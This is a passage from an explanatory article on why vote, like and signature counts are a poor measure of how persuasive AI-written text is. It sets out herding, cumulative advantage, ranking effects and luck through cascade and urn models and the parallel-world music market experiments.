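# Telling AI persuasive skill from herding, cumulative advantage and luck in field evidence

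## Why success in public does not measure persuasive skill

AI persuasion is the use of AI-generated text or conversation to change what people believe or do. The systems used are mostly large language models, which write fluent prose on request and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use them to write social media posts, adverts, petitions and comments, often without telling readers. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generates more than 40% of the long posts on the professional social network LinkedIn.

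In controlled experiments on persuasion, researchers measure a person's opinion before and after giving them a message or a chat partner. On live platforms, usually nobody takes such a measurement, and observers have only counts of votes, likes, shares or signatures. Some AI-written items collect very large counts, but this doesn't prove that the models persuade well, because the persuasive force of a text is only one of many causes of its count.

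### From publication to a high score

A resident might ask a model for a post arguing that the city should close a street to cars, then submit it to a forum like Reddit, where readers vote posts up or down.

How many people get the chance to see a forum post depends on the site's rules, the time of posting and the competing posts, and hardly at all on the argument. *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017), a study of Reddit, describes the bad luck of posts that go up within the same hour as a popular one and do worse because of it.

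A visitor then has to notice the post. Hogg and Lerman (*Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, 2014) showed lists of 100 science stories to paid online workers and estimated that a story at the top gets about five times the attention of one in the middle. The post's text also affects whether visitors notice it, mostly through the title. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, describes an experiment in which researchers resubmitted 85 images under titles that a statistical model rated as good or bad. Posts with good titles scored three times as high as those with bad ones.

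People often notice an item without reading it. Only about a quarter of Hogg and Lerman's participants opened even one full story, and the others voted on titles and summaries. Advertising gets even less attention. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, showed posts for the racial justice organisation Color of Change to about a million Facebook users. Only 0.53% interacted with the post in any way, and 0.24% clicked its link.

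People who do read the argument for closing the street may or may not believe it, depending on the text and on what they thought beforehand. The word "persuasion" properly refers to this step, and the forum has no record of it.

Whether readers vote for a story depends on both its text and the vote count shown next to it. Hogg and Lerman found that people who opened a story voted for it 50% of the time when the page hid earlier votes and 66% of the time when the page displayed them. Other votes are fake, and Reddit removes nearly two million of these a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026).

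*Judging a book by its cover* (2021) explains that votes on Reddit make up a post's score, and the score determines its visibility. A few early votes move the street post up the list, where more visitors see it, and those visitors see a larger number beside the title when they decide whether to vote. After some rounds of this, the post may have thousands of votes even though its text has not changed.

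### Skill, herding, cumulative advantage, ranking and luck

Persuasive skill is how much a message or conversation changes what a person believes or does, compared with a stated alternative, when that person cannot see how others reacted. To measure it for the street post, one could give half of a group of residents the AI text on paper and the other half a text by a council officer, then ask everyone about the street. The alternative has to be stated because a text that is more persuasive than no text may still be less persuasive than the council officer's.

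Readers on the forum also see social signals, which are visible traces of what others did, such as votes, likes or signatures. Herding means choosing or rating something partly because others have visibly done so. For example, a reader is herding if they upvote the street post at 40 votes but would have scrolled past it at zero. MIT News describes an experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor on a news site, in which giving a comment a random favourable rating made its next viewer 32% more likely to rate it favourably.

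Cumulative advantage is a process in which early success raises the chance of later success, whatever caused the early success. It can happen without herding. Suppose a forum hides vote counts but still sorts posts by them. Each visitor judges the posts independently, but more visitors see a post that started well, so it keeps gaining votes.

A ranking effect is a change in an item's success caused by where a platform displays it and to whom, and it can occur without earlier votes. If a moderator pins the street post to the top of the page, or the feed happens to show it to more cyclists than van drivers, its score rises.

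Luck is the part of an outcome that would change if the same content went out again to a similar audience. The natural test is to post the content again. Reddit users often do something close to this, and *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) cites a finding by Gilbert that over half of the popular images on the site had been posted a few times without getting much attention before they succeeded. Not all of that is luck by this definition, since a repost may have a better title or appear in a friendlier community.

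These causes interact. Luck determines which people see a message in the first half hour, and herding and ranking then amplify the effect of their reactions. Social amplification is the extra success that comes from other people's visible reactions, or from the added exposure those reactions bring.

### Attention, approval and changed belief

Even without any amplification, a count of clicks or likes might not measure persuasion. A message can get a reader's attention (an open or a click), get their approval (a like or an upvote) or change their belief, and it can do one of these without the others. *Multi-element Persuasion in Social Media Health Communication* (2026) uses likes, comments and shares as indirect evidence of persuasion but acknowledges that they do not directly measure a change in attitude or behaviour.

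An advert can gain more likes without gaining more clicks. *Social Influence in Social Advertising* (Huang and Lin, 2026) reports a field experiment on a social media platform that varied how many likes users saw on an advert. The platform was the Chinese app WeChat, and the experiment covered 5.5 million showings of 82 adverts, according to HKUST (2025), Lin's university. The first visible like raised the rates of both liking and clicking by nearly a percentage point. Further likes brought more likes but, on average, no more clicks. The researchers' explanation is that people feel pressure to conform when they like an advert, because likes are public, but not when they click, because clicks are private. They also think people discount likes that they suspect others gave out of politeness. For little-known brands, however, more likes did bring more clicks.

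Attention and belief can even move in opposite directions, so engagement can be a misleading measure of persuasion. Donati and Song kept their Facebook posts identical and randomized the comments underneath. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and link clicks by 15%. In a companion survey experiment using similar comments, opposing comments made attitudes less favourable to the organisation's cause and cut donations to it by 7.2%.

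A few platforms record something closer to belief. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, users award a mark called a delta to comments that changed their view. A covert experiment with AI-written comments used this measure. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) calls deltas a rare and valuable signal, but they miss partial shifts and shifts that the user does not acknowledge.

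### A notation for separating the causes

Let Y(m, s, r) be one reader's response to message m when the platform displays it with social signal s at rank r. Here m is the text itself, s might be "no votes visible" or "40 votes visible", and r is the message's place in the list or feed. Y can be any outcome a study records, such as 1 for a vote and 0 for none, or the number of points by which an opinion moved. To support a claim about persuasion, a study must use a Y that is a belief, or an action that the message argues for.

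The skill difference between an AI text and a human one is then

> average of Y(AI text, no signal, r) − average of Y(human text, no signal, r),

with the same r and the same kind of readers on both sides. Amplification is the change in average Y when s or r varies and m stays fixed, for example

> average of Y(m, 40 votes, top of list) − average of Y(m, no signal, middle of list).

Varying r alone shows the effect of ranking, and varying s alone shows the effect of visible reactions. The effect of visible reactions includes herding, as well as the way hostile comments drew Facebook users into responding.

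Each of these averages is an estimand, the exact quantity that a study tries to measure. A campaign manager may also care about the total effect of releasing a text, including amplification. That is a valid estimand too, but it is not the difference in persuasive skill. A writer can deliberately try to increase the total effect, for example by asking readers to comment.

It is hard to measure any of them because nobody can read the street post for the first time twice, once in the AI's words and once in the council officer's. Researchers can solve this problem by randomly assigning each reader one version. The two groups will then be alike on average in their politics, their mood, when they log on and everything else, so a difference in their average responses that is too large to be due to chance must come from the text. To measure amplification, researchers keep the text the same and randomize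 the displayed vote count or the position.

Random assignment keeps the comparison valid only while s and r stay at the values the researcher set. Donati and Song therefore used software that immediately hid every new comment, so that one user's reaction could not become part of the next user's signal. They also set Facebook's advertising system to optimise for reach instead of engagement, because a system that targets people likely to respond may show two versions of an advert to different sorts of people.

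Hogg and Lerman came close to estimating the roles of m, s and r together. They first showed stories in random order without vote counts, and fitted a model in which the chance of a vote equals the chance of seeing a story at its position multiplied by the chance that someone who sees it votes for it. Then they displayed vote counts and compared the actual votes with the model's predictions. Relative to those predictions, stories with the largest counts drew about twice as many votes as stories with the smallest. The corresponding ratio was about three for content and four for position, so vote counts mattered less than content. However, stories with the largest counts were displayed only 165 times, and the experiment measured votes rather than beliefs.

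A raw vote count multiplies together the effects of a post's position, its visible vote count and its text. Suppose that 20,000 people visit the forum on the day when the AI text and the council officer's text both go up. The officer's post sits low in the list, where 5% of visitors notice it and 5% of those vote for it, so it gets 50 votes. The AI post picks up a couple of early votes and rises to the top, where half the visitors notice it. With a large number beside the title, 6% of them vote for it, which gives it 600 votes. Only 4% would have voted for it if no number had been displayed. The AI post gets twelve times as many votes even though its text is weaker, because the total combines a factor of 10 from position, 1.5 from the visible count and 0.8 from the text.

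### Reading skill into a hit, and its absence into a flop

A hit does not by itself show skill, because public counts are so uneven that any large batch of posts will contain some hits. Among the 995,629 LinkedIn posts that Wu and colleagues collected, the median post drew 76 reactions and comments, while the top 1% drew at least 5,074. Someone who publishes a few hundred ordinary posts should expect a hit or two, and those are the posts other people will hear about.

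Averaging over many posts removes much of the luck but doesn't separate the other causes of success. Wu and colleagues used a detector to score how heavily AI had shaped each post, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared posts by the same author. Each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 1.5% more engagement. Ten features of the posts accounted for 92.4% of that association, mainly greater length and fewer links, with a small share from requests to comment, share or follow. Length is part of the text, so the AI's writing may have caused some of the extra engagement. However, the data don't measure what readers came to believe, and the researchers call the work correlational. An author who badly wants a particular post to spread may be more likely to use AI on it.

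A hit is still some evidence of quality. Salganik, Dodds and Watts built an online music market for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. The strongest songs seldom flopped there and the weakest seldom became hits, but quality put few other limits on how well a song could do.

The opposite mistake is to infer a lack of skill from a flop. The council officer's 50 votes reflect a low place in a list, and Gilbert's images sank several times before Reddit made them popular. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) makes the same inference about AI as a whole. Linch grants that AI systems have beaten expert human persuaders in experiments, but gives more weight to an impression that their effects and reach in the world are small, and so places them somewhere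 between the median person and the median professional. Linch counts mass persuasion and the capture of attention as parts of persuasion, and small reach is fair evidence about those, but much weaker evidence about how a text affects someone who reads it. A large number of releases would average out luck, but not correct for accounts with few followers or for successful AI posts that everyone takes for human work.

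## What models of herding, cumulative advantage and luck predict

How much a text's success or failure reveals about it depends on how its count grew. Economists and mathematicians have built simple models of that growth. No real platform matches them closely, but researchers can use them to calculate how often a weaker text beats a stronger one and how much of a record score is likely to be luck.

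### When copying others is rational

An information cascade is a run of people who all do what those before them did, whatever they privately think. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) showed that rational people can end up in one. In his example, 100 diners choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, and it is common knowledge that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each diner also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the diner with the one tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner can infer the first one's tip from that choice. It cancels her own, so she goes by the 51% and picks A too. She would have picked A with either tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. All 100 eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically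 certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently developed a version of the same idea that gives exact probabilities. Suppose residents decide one at a time whether to sign a petition to close the street to cars. The closure is equally likely to be a good or bad idea, and everyone wants to sign only if it is good. Each resident reads the petition and forms an impression that is right 60% of the time. Residents can see whether earlier people signed but not what their impressions were, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

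If the closure is in fact a good idea, each person has a 0.6 probability of a favourable impression. Ana goes first and signs if hers is favourable. Ben goes next and can infer her impression from her choice. If she signed and his impression is also favourable, he signs. If she signed and his is unfavourable, the two impressions cancel and he tosses the coin. The probability that both sign is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 0.48. By the same reasoning, the probability that both refuse is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.28. In the remaining 0.24 of cases, one signs and the other refuses.

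Suppose that Ana and Ben have both signed, and Chloe reads the petition and dislikes it. Two signatures followed by an unfavourable impression have a probability of 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.192 if the closure is good and 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.168 if it is bad. A good closure is still slightly more likely, at about 53%, so Chloe signs despite her unfavourable impression. She would also have signed with a favourable one, so the next resident learns nothing from her signature and should sign too, as should everyone after. Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way.

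If Ana and Ben act differently, their actions cancel out, and Chloe is in the same position Ana was. The chance that no cascade has started is multiplied by 0.24 with every two residents, so it is below 0.1% after ten. Of the cascades that form, 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.28), or about 63%, are correct. A resident who ignored everyone else would be right 60% of the time, so watching the crowd adds only about three percentage points. If the residents could pool the impressions of 100 people and follow the majority, they would be right about 98% of the time.

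A petition in such a cascade might have 10,000 signatures, but they carry only the information in the first two. Which impressions come first is a matter of luck. Everyone signs if the first two people have favourable impressions and the next two have unfavourable ones, but nobody signs if the order is reversed.

In this model, signatures can also be a poor guide to which of two texts is more persuasive. If one petition text leaves 60% of its readers with a favourable impression, a rival text for the same closure leaves only 40% with one, and residents reason as before, the stronger text leads to universal signing 63% of the time and the weaker one 37%. If a campaign releases each text once, in separate towns, only the stronger one succeeds in 40% of cases and only the weaker one in 14%. In the other 46%, both succeed or both fail, and an observer would conclude that the texts were equally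 persuasive.

These figures depend on details of the model. If residents followed their own impression in a tie instead of tossing a coin, 69% of cascades would be correct, because Ben's action would always reveal what he thought. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review by the original trio and a fourth economist, similarly notes that overconfident people stick to their own impressions, which gives those after them better information. It also explains that cascades need coarse choices. If each resident wrote down how likely the closure was to be a good idea, later residents could work out that resident's impression from the number. A signature or an upvote is about as coarse as a choice can be. However, most petition pages don't show how many people read the text and left without signing, so real readers see less than Chloe did.

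In practice, people sometimes reject good options because others did. The review cites a study in which patients on a transplant waiting list turned down good kidneys that patients ahead of them had refused.

Cascades are also fragile. Chloe was only 53% sure when she signed, and the ten-thousandth signer is no surer. If a newspaper publishes one unfavourable impression, independent and as reliable as any resident's, the next resident with an unfavourable impression will refuse. A petition whose signers had each found the text convincing should survive such news much better, but the number of signatures would look the same until the news arrived.

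### Votes that attract votes

The standard model of cumulative advantage is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

The colours can stand for two equally good messages that start with one vote each. Visitors come across each message in proportion to its votes, and they like both equally well. The first new vote is equally likely to go to either. If red gets it, red leads 2–1 and has a two-thirds chance of getting the next vote. After two new votes, the score is therefore 3–1, 2–2 or 1–3, each with a probability of one third. After three new votes, the four possible scores have a probability of one quarter each, and all possible scores remain equally likely however many votes follow.

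The shares eventually settle, but at random values. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the classic result that if an urn starts with one ball of each colour, the final share of red is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Red ends up with more than three quarters of the votes a quarter of the time, and so does black, so in half of all releases one of two identical messages gets at least three times as many votes as the other. In one release in ten, the winner gets more than 95% of the votes.

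Early votes matter far more than later ones. The message that gets the first new vote finishes ahead 75% of the time. When red leads 3–1, its expected final share is 75%, with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. At 300–100 the expected share is the same, but the standard deviation is only about 2 points. Someone who starts watching at that stage will see a steady three-to-one preference for a message that is no better than its rival.

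Suppose the red message really is better. Visitors still come across messages in proportion to their votes, but a visitor who sees the red message is 10% more likely to vote for it than one who sees the black message is to vote for that. Pemantle describes a way to analyse such urns, in which each vote produces new votes at a rate that depends on its colour. Red votes multiply faster, so red's share must eventually approach 100%, but this can take a very long time. The better message is still behind about 35% of the time after 1,000 votes and about 22% of the time after a million. With a 50% advantage, it is behind after 1,000 votes in only about 5% of releases.

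Some evidence supports the assumption that popularity affects what people see but not how they judge it. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed data from the music market that Salganik's team built. They found that other people's choices affected which songs participants sampled, but not whether participants downloaded the songs they sampled.

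A small change in the rules can remove the randomness from the final share. In a variant called Friedman's urn, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. A forum might work like this if every vote for one post also brought a few readers to its rival. Pemantle reports that the share of red then always converges to one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of its own colour and only one of the other. But the convergence can be too slow to matter in practice. When each draw adds nine balls of its own colour and one of the other, the total has to grow 32-fold before the expected effect of an early imbalance halves, and most posts are forgotten long before that.

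### Success as quality plus luck

The cascade and the urn describe how luck builds up. A third model skips the process and describes only the result. Write the success of a post as

> S = q + e,

where q is quality and e is luck. Public counts are so uneven that S works better as the logarithm of a vote count than as the count itself. All three quantities are measured from their averages, q and e are independent, and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Quality here means everything that would stay the same if the post went out again, including its title, its topic and the size of the author's following. Persuasive skill is at most one part of it.

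Let ρ be the share of the variance in success that comes from quality:

> ρ = variance of q / (variance of q + variance of e).

A post's expected quality, given its success, is then ρ × S. Success measures quality perfectly when ρ is 1 and provides no information about it when ρ is 0, in which case the best guess for any post is the average.

Suppose that ρ = 0.3 and an AI-written post is 3 standard deviations above average in success, in the top 0.13% of posts. Expected quality accounts for 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 of those standard deviations, and expected luck accounts for the other 2.1. If the author released the same post again to a similar audience, its expected success would be 0.9 standard deviations above average, around the top 18%. Quality varies less than success does, so the post's expected quality is about 1.6 standard deviations above average on the scale of quality itself, near the top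 5%. The chance that the post is of below-average quality is only about 2.5%.

So a big hit is decent evidence that a post is better than average, but much weaker evidence that it is better than another successful post. If the AI post scored 3 and a human one scored 2, the AI post has about a 68% chance of being better, even though it did far better in public.

Selecting the top post makes the error larger. A post chosen without looking at its score has expected luck of zero, but the top scorer has the highest combined quality and luck, so on average it has a lot of both. With ρ at 0.3, luck makes up 70% of its expected lead over the average post. The best of 100 posts will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, of which about 1.8 is luck. The best of 10,000 will score about 3.9 above, of which 2.7 is luck. Searching a hundred times as many posts therefore raises the winner's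 expected quality by only 0.4 but its expected luck by 0.9. The winner is also usually not the highest-quality post. Among 10,000 posts, the highest q would be about 2.1, while the top scorer's expected q is about 1.2.

This matters for AI because models can produce so many texts. If AI systems write 10,000 posts and people write 1,000, with the same spread of quality and luck in both groups, the most successful post has a 10 in 11 chance of being an AI one. Someone who compares the most famous AI post with the most famous human one will probably conclude that AI writes better, even though the two groups are equally good.

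Favouring early winners can still make sense. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) analyses an organisation that wants to pick the more able of two competitors from rough measures of their performance. It proves that the best selection process favours whoever did well early, even when noise is much larger than the differences in ability. This process makes early luck persist. A platform that similarly promotes posts that start well may be making good use of limited information, but an outside observer who takes the final scores as a measure of quality will still be misled.

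### Why the most successful may not be the most able

In the model with bell-shaped luck, a higher score always means higher expected quality, however small ρ is. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that this relationship can fail, and Liu and Tsay explain the argument in *A normative theory of luck* (2023). Performance depends on merit and on how strongly the surroundings reinforce early success, and the strength of reinforcement varies more than merit does. A post that starts well does modestly well where reinforcement is weak, but can get an enormous score where it is very strong. Most enormous scores therefore come from places with very strong reinforcement, where early luck matters more and merit matters less. The top performers can therefore have lower expected merit than those just below them. Denrell writes on a personal research page that an extreme result points to strong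 rich-get-richer dynamics more than to exceptional skill.

The statistical core of this is the shape of the luck. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, use a simple model in which half of all firms have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0, and performance is skill plus luck. They compare bell-shaped luck with luck from a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a performer with a given score is one of the skilled ones:

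| Score | Bell-shaped luck | Long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 75% | 72% |
| 3 | 92% | 67% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |

If luck follows a bell curve, a score of 10 is almost impossible without skill. If luck is long-tailed, anyone who scores 10 must have been very lucky, and a performer with a skill of 0 is almost as likely to get there as one with a skill of 1. The strongest evidence of skill is therefore a score that is good but not extreme. Above that score, the chance that the performer is skilled falls back towards 50%, the chance for a performer picked at random. It never falls below 50%, so top scorers are still at least as likely to be skilled as the average performer.

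Denrell and colleagues also simulated replacing the worst 10% of firms with new ones in each period. If each firm keeps the long-tailed luck it started with, the share of skilled firms first rises and later sinks back to nearly 50%, because only firms with extreme luck survive for very long. If every firm gets new luck in each period, the share of skilled firms keeps rising, even with long tails. Similarly, a post that stays at the top of a feed for ten days may have had a single piece of luck that lasted. Ten separate posts by one author that all do well are stronger evidence of skill, though a large following could have helped all of them.

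Liu and Tsay describe a test of the 2012 argument with 8,297 acts on the American Billboard Hot 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 saw their next single peak between 40 and 45 on average, while those that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. The argument predicts this fall. If the biggest hits reflected the greatest talent, the acts behind them should also have done best with their next single. The next single's chart position isn't a direct measure of talent, though, since it also depends on promotion and on how listeners reacted to the first hit.

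The dip can occur in the middle of the range instead of at the very top. Liu and Tsay modelled ten academic papers competing for citations. A paper's chance of being cited grows exponentially with its appeal, which is its quality (between 0 and 1) plus b times its share of past citations. The strength of reinforcement, b, is the same for every paper. If b is 4, a paper with all the past citations is 55 times as likely to get the next one as an equally good paper with none, while the best possible paper is at most 2.7 times as likely to get it as the worst if their past shares are equal. The most-cited papers then tend to be the best, because reaching the top takes both quality and an early start, but in the middle of the range more citations can go with lower quality. If b is 2, average quality rises with citations throughout.

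In surveys where academics voted on pairs of papers, Liu and Tsay found a similar dip in management research at around 250 to 400 citations, and a flatter stretch in psychology. They call the surveys exploratory, and each pool contained only 64 papers, so the dip could be due to chance in which papers were included. On social media, one post may reach a few dozen followers while another enters a recommendation feed with an audience of millions. Because reinforcement differs this much, the 2012 version is the more natural guide to viral posts, but choosing between the versions requires knowing how much reinforcement varies on the particular platform.

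### Why a single history cannot settle it

The calculations with ρ assumed that its value was known, but it can't be learned from one round of results, however many posts the round contains. An observer sees each post's success, S, but not its quality, q, and luck, e, separately. Success follows the same bell curve, with a variance of 1, whether quality has a variance of 0.3 and luck 0.7, or quality 0.7 and luck 0.3. More posts would let the observer draw the curve more precisely, but it would still fit both explanations equally well.

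Watching how a count grows doesn't necessarily help either. In Pólya's urn, the probability of a sequence of draws depends only on how many balls of each colour come up, not on their order. For instance, red-red-black, red-black-red and black-red-red each have a probability of 1/12. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti then implies that draws from the urn have exactly the same statistical pattern as independent votes with a fixed bias that was set by chance at the start. Suppose that red gets about 75% of the votes on a forum from beginning to end. No analysis of that one sequence can tell whether three quarters of visitors prefer red and ignore earlier votes, or whether the messages are equally good and red was lucky in its first few votes.

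According to Salganik and colleagues, the basic obstacle to testing models of social influence is that the models predict how outcomes vary between repeated runs, but in ordinary life there is only one run. *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) describes the form this problem takes in data collected over time. Posts that did well yesterday tend to do well today. This could be because success breeds success, but lasting advantages, such as a good title or a famous author, would produce the same correlation even if nobody could see the votes.

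Extreme inequality in public counts, which some people take as a sign of herding, can also arise without it. Models of cumulative advantage produce long tails, in which a few items get hundreds of times as many votes as a typical one. But van de Rijt and colleagues note that long tails can also come from a convex link between an unobserved trait and success, meaning that equal steps in the trait bring larger and larger steps in success. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve, a post of average quality gets 10 votes, and each standard deviation of quality multiplies the votes by 7.4. A post one standard deviation above average then gets 74 votes, and a post three standard deviations above gets about 4,000. The distribution has a very long tail even though no reader has seen anyone else's vote.

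A slightly better post can plausibly take most of the shares if each reader has time to share only one post a day and readers mostly agree about which is best. Economists call this the superstar effect. Salganik and colleagues point out that models of this type usually treat quality as known and assume that it determines success, so they cannot explain why experts are so bad at predicting hits. The experts' poor record supports herding and luck, but not decisively, because experts may also fail if quality is real but hard to recognise in advance.

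A second release under the same conditions makes it possible to estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from quality and how much from luck. If the same posts go out to two separate, similar audiences, each post has the same q in both but a new e, so the correlation between the two sets of scores equals ρ. Averaging scores from several releases reduces the effect of luck. With ρ at 0.3, quality accounts for 68% of the variance in the average of five releases and 81% in the average of ten. The audiences must not see each other's reactions, or the luck of the first release would carry over into the second. Salganik's team met this condition by running its music market as several parallel worlds.

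## Experiments that release the same items to parallel groups

In October 2004, Salganik and colleagues opened a website where visitors could listen to songs and download the ones they liked. Over the next five months, 14,341 people took part, most of them young Americans. They all chose from the same 48 songs, but the site secretly assigned them at random to separate groups. Most of these groups were parallel worlds, in which visitors could see how often people in their own world had downloaded each song but knew nothing about the other worlds. This let the researchers observe the same songs being released several times.

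### The music market

Salganik and colleagues needed unknown songs, so that visitors could learn about popularity only from the site. They drew 201 bands at random from a music-hosting website and dropped any that had become too well known, for instance by playing in more than ten US states. Of the bands they contacted, 51 agreed to supply a song, and 48 songs fitted legibly on a screen. A student radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the bands.

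Visitors saw a menu of band names and song titles. Clicking a title played the song, and visitors rated it from one to five stars before deciding whether to download it. The average visitor listened to between three and four songs and downloaded just over one.

A fifth of the visitors went into the independent condition, where the menu showed no download counts. The rest went into eight social worlds of about 700 people each, where the menu showed the counts. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

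The team ran this design twice. Experiment 1, with 7,149 people, showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. Experiment 2, with 7,192 people, showed them in a single column, sorted by downloads in the social worlds and shuffled in the independent condition. In the notation Y(m, s, r), experiment 1 varied the social signal s and randomized the position r, while experiment 2 changed s and r together, as most platforms do.

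Visitors paid attention to the counts, especially when the site also sorted songs by them. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that in the social worlds of experiment 1, a visitor had about a 20% chance of listening to the song that was then most popular and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In experiment 2, which sorted the songs by count, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

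### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

The researchers measured a song's success by its market share. If song i has d_i downloads and there are S songs, its share is

> m_i = d_i / (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_S).

They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists often use for incomes. Because the shares add up to 1, it simplifies to

> G = (sum of |m_i − m_j| over all songs i and j) / (2 × S).

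G is 0 if all songs have the same share, and close to 1 if one song out of many gets every download.

Unpredictability is the amount by which a song's share differs from one world to another:

For each song i, u_i is the difference in the song's share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds. U is the average of u_i over all songs.

Suppose three songs get 60, 30 and 10 downloads in one world and 20, 70 and 10 in a second. In the first world, the gaps between the songs' shares are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1. The formula counts each pair of songs twice, so G = 2/6 = 0.33. In the second world, the gaps add up to 1.2 and G = 0.40. Between the worlds, the first two songs' shares differ by 0.4 each and the third song's share is the same, so U = 0.8/3 = 0.27. Multiplying U by half the number of songs gives 0.4, the fraction of downloads in one world that would have to move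 to a different song to match the other world.

Two groups of people will usually differ somewhat in their choices even without any influence. To measure how much, the researchers randomly split the independent group into two halves of about 700 people and compared them, repeating the process 1,000 times.

The Gini values in the table come from Salganik and Watts, and the percentages are converted from the values of U that Krumme and colleagues list.

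| | Gini, counts hidden | Gini, counts shown | Downloads that would have to move, counts hidden | Downloads that would have to move, counts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (random positions) | 0.24 | 0.28–0.42 | 12% | 19% |
| Experiment 2 (sorted by downloads) | 0.19 | 0.45–0.56 | 10% | 30% |

Showing the counts made success more unequal and less predictable in both experiments. Experiment 2 also sorted the songs, which made success in every one of its social worlds more unequal than in the most unequal world of experiment 1. Salganik and Watts compare this increase to the difference in income inequality between France and Peru. The increase in unpredictability from experiment 1 to experiment 2 is less certain (p ≈ 0.06).

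### The best, middling and worst songs

Songs that did well in the independent condition also tended to do well in the social worlds, although with a lot of scatter. The best songs were the least predictable in market share, since they had the most downloads to gain or lose. Middling songs were the least predictable in rank, because their shares were so close together that a few downloads could move a song many places.

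One slightly above-average song, "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky, shows how much a song's downloads could differ between social worlds. *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) lists its downloads in the eight social worlds of experiment 1 as 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28. If visitors had chosen independently, these counts would typically have differed from their average of 23 by about 5, but they differed by about 11. The number of people who listened to the song ranged from 48 to 124, while the proportion of listeners who downloaded it varied no more than chance could easily explain. This fits the finding by Krumme and colleagues that other people's downloads affected which songs visitors listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

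### Popularity without influence as a measure of quality

To judge whether a song did better or worse than it deserved, the researchers used its market share in the independent condition as the measure of its quality. Visitors in that condition came from the same pool as everyone else but could not see what others had chosen, and the songs appeared in random order, so no song had a better position on average. Differences in share therefore reflected the songs and the visitors' tastes, apart from sampling noise.

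This measure reflects the taste of one population, which may differ from a song's worth. Salganik and Watts accept this point in their 2009 paper and use the word "appeal" instead of "quality". They also show how much the measure depends on the audience. They repeated experiment 2 with 2,930 people, recruited mainly by emailing participants in an unrelated study. The new participants were older, more often male and more international. They listened to twice as many songs but rated them lower, at an average of 2.6 stars instead of 3.3.

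The repeat experiment, which had two social worlds and one independent condition, again found that visible counts made success more unequal and less predictable. But different songs won, and songs' appeal in the two populations had a correlation of only 0.37. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight social worlds of experiment 2, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Claims that an AI text is "better" than a human one may also hold only for the population tested, because a text that persuades Reddit users may not persuade pensioners.

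The measure also combines the appeal of a song's title with the quality of the song. Krumme and colleagues found almost no relation between how often people clicked on a song and how often those who listened then downloaded it. A song with a catchy title could therefore score higher than a song that listeners liked more, even in the independent condition. Similarly, a persuasive text could score higher because of a good headline rather than a good argument.

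Salganik and Watts also tested how well one set of results predicts another, compared with a guess that all 48 songs would get equal shares. Knowing every song's share in the independent condition of experiment 2 reduced the error in predicting a social world of that experiment by only 16%. In the repeat, the reduction was 38%. Using results from a social world in the other population reduced the error by only 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the other.

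The researchers call this exercise purely suggestive, and predicting 48 exact shares is a demanding test. Still, it is a reason not to treat a petition's success on one site as a forecast for another site with different users. Averaging over many worlds helps prediction a lot. Songs' average ranks across the eight social worlds correlated at 0.93 between experiments 1 and 2, which drew visitors from the same website.

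### False popularity and recovery

Salganik and Watts tested whether a false download count could carry a weak song, as early luck might, in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). The experiment had 12,207 participants, of whom 9,996 came after a start-up period in which the songs collected genuine downloads. The researchers then inverted the ranking in two worlds by swapping the counts of the most and least popular songs, the second and second-last, and so on. After that, the site accurately added new downloads to the false counts. A third world kept its true counts.

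For most songs, the false popularity became real as visitors acted on it, but the very best songs regained their popularity. The false counts also reduced downloads. About 2,000 people visited each world, and they made 2,898 downloads in the world with true counts but only 2,197 and 2,160 in the two worlds where the researchers had inverted them.

In van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argues that such recovery is the normal outcome. A weaker option can keep its lead only if

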